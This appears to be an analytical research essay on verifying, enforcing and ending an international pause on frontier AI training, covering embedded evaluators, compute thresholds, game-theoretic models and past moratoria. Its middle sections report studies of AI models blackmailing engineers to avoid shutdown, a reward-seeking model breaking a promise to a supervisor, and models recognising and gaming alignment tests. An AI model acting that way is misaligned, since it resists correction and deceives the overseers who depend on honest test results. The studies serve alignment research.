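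METR's first weeks at Anthropic showed how much redaction can limit this kind of work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

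This arrangement is useful for a pause because a trusted evaluator can confirm that a company is complying without revealing the company's progress. But a rival has to trust the evaluator too, and China has little reason to accept an American nonprofit's word about evidence that an American company has removed.

OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves four organisations but is narrower:

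- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR and Goodfire have agreements of their own.

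Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

In September, Altman had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's promise. The criticism seems fair, since a team limited to six weeks and one subject does not have the access an employee has.

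Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. So far, the companies have chosen the evaluators and could stop inviting them. A treaty inspector would need a legal right to enter and access to chips as well as models, and would report to a foreign government. Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can help work out inspection procedures, but they can't detect a project at a company that hasn't let them in.

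### How many chips and sites inspectors must watch

Verification becomes harder as the limit on training gets lower, because a smaller cluster can break it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, or about 8 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Dividing a compute limit by that number gives the minimum number of H100s needed to reach the limit in that time. Each chip cost about $31,000 in 2025 and uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

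| Limit on training (operations) | H100s needed to break it in 90 days | Cost of the chips | Power | Most clusters of that size per million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 130,000 | $4 billion | 180 megawatts | 7 |
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | $400 million | 18 megawatts | 77 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | $40 million | 1.8 megawatts | 770 |
| 10²⁴ | 130 | $4 million | 180 kilowatts | 7,700 |

The last column is an upper limit, because most chips are in large data centres, but the world has many millions of H100s or their equivalent. Real training runs work below full speed, so they would need two or three times as many chips. A violator willing to wait a year would need only a quarter as many.

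A training limit of 10²⁷ or 10²⁶ FLOP would be fairly easy to police. A secret cluster large enough to break it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and use as much electricity as a town, so intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, a large enough cluster would fit in an ordinary office building. The draft would therefore require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 chips. A million H100s could form almost 60,000 such clusters. To find all the experiments that need fewer than eight chips, inspectors would have to look for more than 125,000 possible clusters per million H100s.

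As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less computing power. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, inspectors would have to lower the limit by one row of the table about every two years to keep preventing those capabilities. Restrictions on research would slow this down, but they face all the difficulties on Scher's list. Violators could also connect many small clusters over the internet. Training across sites is less efficient, but 1,300 chips could be split among only 82 sites with no more than 16 chips each.

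### How long an agreement could last

Even if inspectors can catch cheating, both countries have to think the monitoring is worth its cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

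Suppose the leader stops. Let *G* be the gap between the countries, *a* the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and *d* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

(1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) months.

Gan assumes that a follower six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up, a figure from the AI Futures Project. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, this implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Because the follower relies so heavily on diffusion from the leader, a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests.

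If both countries pause and one secretly restarts, the other has to find out and restart too before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. The time it has to do this is called the response window. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up, minus any delay before the leader can restart. If the leader cheats, Gan assumes a window of 12 months.

In the main example, governments value their own survival at 1 and full control of the future at a further 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These numbers are invented. They give each country the following payoffs before it pays for monitoring:

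| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

For example, a joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing breach. The chance that they discover one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that is caught gets 1.0, because the other restarts, and a country that escapes gets 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive when the average of these is no more than the 2.5 from complying, which requires

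*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0). Neither will accept monitoring that costs more than this gain, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring at that level deters a breach, and so makes the agreement possible, only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause even though neither side's models improve. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. A country that cheats in the second year has far more chips than one that cheats on the first day, so it catches up sooner, and inspectors have to work harder to catch it in time. (The same build-up of chips is a source of overhang when a pause ends.)

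| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Cost of sufficient monitoring | Gain from pausing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9. After that, a government that reviewed the agreement would prefer to race. The example assumes that the countries had planned a pause of 36 months and that the leader can restart without delay. Changing one assumption at a time gives these dates:

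| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspectors verify that both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader's window also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |
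| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. Slower growth in compute would also help. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its time to catch up would no longer shrink. That is a good reason for a treaty to limit chip production as well as training, although Gan doesn't model what such a limit would cost.

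The exact date is not very reliable because, with equal stakes and other values unchanged, it depends heavily on a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a country would rather wait than respond to a breach, so the threat to restart is not a deterrent. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though a follower that cheated from the start would still reach the end of the model's race after the leader.

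To deter cheating at the start, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching it in time, because even a modest chance of losing the pause outweighs the gain. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which is a more serious problem for anyone worried about extinction. The most that both countries would pay for monitoring would give inspectors only a 49% chance of catching a breach. A treaty meant to stop every attempt to build superintelligence would need much cheaper monitoring or governments that valued it far more.

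Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project have proposed a US-Chinese agreement called Plan A, with a pause from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. As in any long pause, compute would have time to grow, so inspections good enough for the first year might be too slow by the third.

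### Keeping every country a safe distance away

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed this problem by limiting Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to get enough material for a bomb. This period, called the breakout time, was meant to give other countries long enough to notice and respond.

A pause could work in the same way, with governments banning both dangerous models and any combination of models and chips that could produce one too quickly. Supporters of this design suggest a breakout time, the time needed to produce a dangerous model, of at least two to three years. They count a model as dangerous if it could improve itself without people or help someone carry out an attack with a biological weapon. They choose such a long target because estimates may be badly wrong, and an estimated three years might turn out to be one.

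The limits on chips and model capability would change with circumstances. If someone published a better algorithm, regulators could reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold, or order companies to delete their strongest models. A country could keep a more capable model if it accepted fewer chips. Some supporters already favor deleting the weights of GPT-6-level models because they think such models would greatly speed up AI research.

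Gan's response window measures how soon a cheat could overtake its rival, while breakout time in the Iranian approach measures how soon a cheat could reach a dangerous capability, whoever is ahead. Breakout time is therefore better suited to the risk of losing control of AI. The Iranian approach also directly addresses Gan's clock, because regulators would tighten the limits as breakout time shortened.

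Breakout time is harder to measure for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can calculate it from the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium, and each kilogram takes about the same work to enrich. AI progress can speed up as models improve, and experts' forecasts for the automation of AI research differ by years. Two governments could look at the same chips and models and disagree about whether breakout was one year away or four. Deleting models would also achieve little if equally capable ones were available to download. Better measurement could not have kept the United States in the Iran nuclear deal, which it left in 2018 for political reasons.

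### Making a breach costly

In Gan's model, the only punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. Sanctions could add to that punishment. If a country caught cheating lost a further 1.1 on the scale above, inspectors would need only a 21% chance of catching it in time, instead of 32%. The shortest workable response window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.3, and the agreement could last until about month 31. This assumes that other countries would impose the sanctions, even though sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them too.

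A ban on exports of chips and chip-making machines is the most obvious sanction. It works slowly, because it limits how many chips a country can add but leaves the existing ones running. Gan estimates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the spread of knowledge from the leader would lengthen it to 14.9. Better security at leading laboratories might therefore delay a follower longer than another round of export controls. Because the United States already restricts these exports, it also has less left to threaten, unless it first relaxes its controls as part of a deal.

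Military force works fastest against large data centres, which are easy to see and cannot be hidden or moved quickly. But someone could copy the model's weights elsewhere before an attack, and force is useless against a cluster that nobody has found. Attacking a nuclear power would also risk a war that could kill millions of people. A threat to attack one is believable only if the government making it fears the AI project more than it fears that war. That would take very strong evidence, and the evidence may be ambiguous.

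Enforcement is much easier within a country than between countries. Governments can fine companies, cut off their electricity or prosecute their managers, and large developers would find it hard to operate in secret. A short pause among companies in one country would therefore need little beyond ordinary regulation.

### Would a ban need a surveillance state?

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He would exempt specialised systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AI companies could keep selling access to existing models while making them more secure and helping to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical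 rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Constantin also reports that Hodak thinks today's models already count as artificial general intelligence.

Hodak's objection is weak against the pause that Hendrycks described, at least at first. The largest training runs take place in a small number of enormous buildings owned by well-known companies. Monitoring these buildings would intrude on those companies, but it would not require searching homes or reading private messages. Governments already keep resident inspectors at nuclear power plants without monitoring everyone who studies physics.

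The objection becomes stronger as the pause goes on. An indefinite pause gives algorithms time to improve, so a limit that covers a few dozen sites today would have to cover thousands within several years to prevent the same capabilities. Governments could try to avoid that by restricting research, but then they would have to supervise people and ideas as well as buildings. Scher's list of measures includes monitoring software, secure workplaces without personal phones, and sting operations. These might resemble the rules for people who work with state secrets if they applied only to a few thousand employees of AI companies, but applying them to every programmer would come close to what Hodak fears.

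Some safeguards could reduce the intrusion. An automated system could report only violations, an international judge could approve searches, and rewards for whistleblowers require no general monitoring. None of these helps much once an ordinary computer can train a dangerous model. Governments could probably enforce Hendrycks's pause without mass surveillance for a few years. The number of years depends on how well they can slow the research that lets smaller clusters train dangerous models.

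## Whether the time gained would make AI safer

A well-enforced pause of a few years is worth having only if AI is safer at the end of it. That depends partly on how much safety research achieves during the pause, and partly on how much danger builds up as chip factories keep running and researchers keep finding better ways to train models.

In Bostrom's model, the best length of delay depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk, a rate he had to assume. Recent alignment research gives some idea of how much researchers could do without stronger models.

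### What existing models can teach

Some researchers think alignment work needs a steady supply of stronger models, because each generation has faults that nobody foresaw. Belrose argued this in 2023, and it is why Amodei thinks a pause that year would have come too early. Others think researchers have hardly begun to understand the models they already have and could spend years studying them.

Anthropic had earlier found that some AI models, when put into fictional dilemmas, blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such misbehaviour through training. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more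 examples.

The best training material was quite different from the test. It showed a user facing the dilemma and the AI giving careful advice. With 3 million tokens (fragments of text), it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, which had about 85 million, and the model also did better on a separate audit of its behaviour. Another method used stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The method cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

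The experiments did not need a frontier model. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic had since released stronger models. But researchers found the fault only after models began to act as agents. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for chatbots but failed when the model had tools and a goal of its own. So a stronger generation of models revealed the problem, and a year later researchers were still using that generation to learn how to fix it.

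The first remedy, training on dilemmas like those in the test, improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Today's models already have this problem, so researchers can work on it without training stronger ones.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault that is harder to see. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what the automated grader rewards instead of what its developers want, and the difference is invisible whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, the researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's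 leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, the researchers call the model "reward-seeking".

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
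|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. More training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted.

This study didn't need a frontier model either. By July 2026 o3 was an old model, and part of the study used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. However, the researchers needed saved versions of a model from the middle of its training run, which outsiders rarely get. They expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more reinforcement learning and as models become more aware of their situation, a prediction that only further training can test.

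Most experiments like these could continue even under MIRI's draft treaty, which bans further training of an existing model if it uses more than 10²³ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a trillion-parameter model on 85 million tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/200 of the limit. Repeating a whole reinforcement learning run might exceed the limit. Governments would also have to decide which alignment research to exempt from the ban on better training methods, because the same experiment can advance both alignment and training methods.

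Some problems become visible mainly in newer models. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well in it and differently elsewhere. Researchers could hardly have studied this problem with the models of 2023.

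Alignment researchers would therefore probably have enough work to fill a two- or three-year pause at the level of late 2026. But they would remain unsure whether their methods hold for much stronger models, because those models wouldn't exist to test them on. After the pause, they would want the frontier to rise in small steps, which overhang makes harder.

### How overhang shortens the delay

Suppose all frontier training stops for two years. A developer's "potential" here means the number of its chips multiplied by the efficiency of the best known training methods, scaled so that the frontier at the start of the pause equals 1. The growth rates below are illustrative.

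Without a pause, chips double each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so potential grows sixfold a year and 36-fold in two years. During the two-year pause, chips still double each year, but algorithms improve only about 1.7-fold a year, or threefold over the two years, because nobody can try new methods in a frontier training run. Potential at the end is therefore 4 × 3 = 12 times the level at which the frontier was frozen.

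Developers could then go from 1 to 12 in a single step. That would put them at a third of the level they would have reached without the pause, a gap that takes ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 0.6 years to close at the usual pace. The two-year pause would therefore have delayed AI by about seven months.

| During a two-year pause | Jump at the end | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms advance as usual | 36-fold | None |
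| Chips advance, algorithms slow to 1.7-fold a year | 12-fold | 0.6 years |
| Chips advance, algorithms stop | 4-fold | 1.2 years |
| Chips stop, algorithms slow to 1.7-fold a year | 3-fold | 1.4 years |
| Both stop | None | 2 years |

Once algorithmic progress has slowed, stopping the growth in chips preserves more of the delay than stopping algorithmic research altogether. It would also be easier to verify.

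Measured rates of algorithmic progress vary considerably. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which works out to about 2.5-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year.

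Both figures average over years when AI did little of the research. Ajeya Cotra judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Current rates may therefore be well above the historical ones. The six-month doubling time for compute in Gan's model is also an assumption. Nobody has measured how much a pause would slow algorithmic progress, because there has never been a pause.

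The conclusion does not depend much on the exact rates. If algorithms normally improve 1.9-fold a year and a pause halves their pace, a two-year pause leaves a delay of just under six months. If they improve ninefold a year, the delay is nine months. With Gan's faster chip growth and the original threefold rate for algorithms, the delay is about five months.

The size of the jump is less certain than the table suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Researchers confined to small runs would probably overlook some of these methods, which would reduce the overhang. But a method that looked only slightly useful during the pause could prove very powerful in the first large run after it, when people would most need to know what to expect.

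### What faster pretraining means for a cap on compute

The draft treaties rely heavily on limits to training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI published data relevant to how well such a limit would work by itself.

The data concern pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens.

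*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

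One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research. *gw's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user gw (2026), offers a more ordinary one. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied all that research, along with unused computing power, in a few quick steps. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing.

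If gw is right, the data show a real overhang that arose by accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Methods and chips accumulated, and then loss fell sharply. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI measured loss on only a small amount of text.

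METR's analysis does not show how fast AI would improve under a cap on compute. It plots loss against each model's release date rather than the compute used to train it, so it can't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. A cap would have prevented only the part of the fall in loss that came from bigger runs, and Patel and Han's evidence suggests that better data and methods can contribute a great deal. Finke likewise assumes that a compute cap alone "will not pause AI development". The faster fall in loss makes continued progress under a cap a more urgent problem.

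A compute cap also produces a different overhang from a full stop, because developers can still use better methods in new models, so only chips accumulate. At the rates in the worked example, models would become three times as good by this measure during a two-year cap, and could then improve fourfold when governments lifted it.

Another option is to limit the loss a model reaches in training instead of the compute used to train it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross a limit only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. A limit on loss applies whether a developer lowers the loss with more compute or better data. But it does not cover the later stages of training. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had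 about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under such a limit. It compares 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. On this estimate, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, though the margin of error for the remaining speed runs from about a third to three-quarters of normal. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models. The result did not depend on whether loss was measured on code or ordinary web text, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's choice of code.

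Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One drawback, in Lorica's summary, is that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning. A pause that limited pretraining but not reinforcement learning could therefore slow AI down while making it harder to align.

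### Replies to the overhang argument

Overhang makes AI development jump after a pause, but it does not make AI arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. In the worked example, researchers get two years with the frontier at a standstill, and every later level of capability still arrives about seven months late. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the extra time gained first. People who think the danger comes mainly from sudden jumps, as Belrose does, might still judge that the harm is greater, while those who mainly want more years of research before a given capability arrives would accept the jump.

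Governments could also avoid the jump by lifting the limits gradually. If they let the frontier rise sixfold a year after the pause, the old pace, the full two-year delay would last as long as the rule did. If they let it rise 36-fold a year, the frontier would catch up with what developers could build in about 17 months, through a series of models instead of one. Researchers could check at each step whether their alignment methods still worked, which would suit Carlsmith's series of gates.

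Gradual release is the best answer to the overhang argument, but the agreement would have to last longer. Inspectors would have to keep monitoring the chips, and each country would know that the first to break the rules could make a large, quick gain. In Gan's model, the build-up of chips makes the agreement harder to maintain every month.

Another reply is to prevent the overhang from building up. Chip limits would do part of this. Larsen and colleagues would also limit algorithmic progress, because methods that a company has discovered but not used can leak or be stolen and reach a less careful developer. This is sensible in principle, but research that needs only a few chips is hard to check.

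Milder slowdowns have overhangs too. When a company waits before letting a new model do research, it holds back a capability that it could release at any moment. Moving chips to other work, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also creates an overhang, because the company could move all the chips back later and progress would then jump. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. Research that does not advance capabilities, including safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. An independent auditor checks the figures.

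Under that plan, a slowdown would give safety researchers more chips as well as more time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable agreement.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that a pause would be a blunder because progress would later resume from a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because it adjusts the speed of progress to what institutions can handle. The two approaches differ less than this implies, because a pause that is lifted gradually is a form of pacing, and ending either one suddenly leaves much the same problem.

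### What would have to be true before training resumed

If a pause is lifted gradually, someone must decide when each step is safe. Finke distinguishes conditions for raising a limit from conditions for ending the agreement, and expects the limit to be raised in a series of steps. A good condition should correspond to the danger, be easy to verify, leave each state enough control over its own affairs, and preferably have worked in an earlier treaty.

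The right condition depends on what the signatories want to prevent. They may have quite different reasons for signing the same limit.

| Objective | Possible condition for relaxing the limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent rogue AI | Researchers can explain a capable model's outputs completely from the concepts it uses internally, or prove mathematically that it meets safety requirements | No agreed definition of a complete explanation, and many developers think proofs are out of reach |
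| Prevent catastrophic misuse | Well-paid testers cannot get harmful output from a capable model in a fixed time | Attackers in the real world have more time |
| Limit unemployment and political upheaval | Each government submits a plan for dealing with advanced AI | A plan may not work |
| Stop companies from racing | A single, internationally monitored project takes over frontier development | One state could refuse to join and so keep the limit in force |

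Passing the test for misuse can be misleading. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to break a system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke grades seven types of condition, and only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's readiness, rates highly for tracking the real danger. It is also harder to verify than most of the others. A fixed date is easy to verify and common in treaties, but it does not show whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected an agreement to lapse could also use its last months to prepare large training runs, which would add to the overhang. Another option, waiting for a period without AI accidents, gives only weak evidence about stronger models, and someone who wanted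 to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

Finke recommends a fixed initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose signatories first agreed to do research and left binding limits for later. The AI agreement would instead start with limits, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

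The plan's weakness is that all limits could end if the talks fail. If chips doubled every year, there would be 32 times as many after five years of a compute cap, and the parties might allow them all to be used at once after failing to agree on what was safe. A slow, fixed schedule of increases would be a safer default, because some limit would remain even if the parties disagreed.

An agreement with no stated exit has worse problems. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no provision for ending it can normally end only if every party agrees, and in most cases no party may withdraw. A government that fears an endless pause would be reluctant to sign. If it did sign and later changed its mind about the danger, it might cheat because it could not lawfully leave. Researchers would also not know what they had to show for the pause to end. The longer governments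 argued about that, the more chips would be available when it did end.

Pachocki's proposal has the same gap. Developers would keep to a limit on loss until they reached "a certain concrete milestone" in monitoring and understanding AI, but the proposal does not specify the milestone. Larsen and colleagues add that it also does not specify who would judge whether a company has kept to the limit.

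Even a clearly stated condition for lifting a limit could fail if it relied on how a model behaves in tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test, and the rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations very different from that training. A company that wanted a limit lifted would have a strong reason to train for the test in this way, and a reward-seeking model might pass because it had worked out what the examiners wanted. Examiners would need tests that the company had never seen and evidence about what happens inside the model.

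In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that any examiner could yet determine whether a dangerously capable model is safe, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that it is. Under heavy pressure to let development continue, auditors would fall back on loose judgments, and companies could go on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover is criticizing plans that let development continue until a model fails a review, but the objection applies equally to the review that would end a pause. If nobody yet knows what evidence would be adequate, finding out should be among the first uses of the time gained.

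Some of that work can start before any pause. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks matter most and which methods would address them. The answers would probably conflict at first, but they might show where the two countries already agree. Companies could also develop their safety policies into conditions strong enough for governments to use in deciding when to raise a limit.

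## What past pauses achieved

No government has stopped frontier AI development, so evidence about pauses has to come from other fields and from AI companies' own short pauses. Three older cases are well documented. In one, researchers paused their own work; in another, rival governments stopped together; and in the third, a government stopped funding the work.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

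In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might spread tumour viruses or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Several of the signatories were putting off their own experiments.

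Nobody inspected laboratories to enforce the moratorium. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed it, though many resented it. Breaking it would have gained them little, because academic biologists earn credit by publishing, and a paper would have revealed the experiment.

The letter also asked for an international meeting, which gave the moratorium a natural end. About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. The full moratorium had lasted about seven months.

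In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared.

Researchers came under commercial pressure just after the moratorium. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976, and laboratories began racing to clone the insulin gene. In 1977 Nicholas Wade reported in Science that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

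Like some AI researchers today, Berg and his colleagues warned about their own field before anything had gone badly wrong. But their field was small, and most of its members worked for universities. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists would now find such an agreement harder to reach because so many work for companies. Companies also develop most frontier AI, so in this respect it looks much more like the race to make insulin in 1977 than the biology of 1974.

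### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government hurried through a last series of tests and announced its own suspension, without a signed agreement. The United States offered to suspend tests for one year at a time, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the country free to resume, though it did not.

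Each side relied on its own instruments to watch the other. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides had proposed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and at sea. Within months, data from new American underground tests suggested that the network would miss many more explosions than the experts had expected. The negotiators never agreed on inspections.

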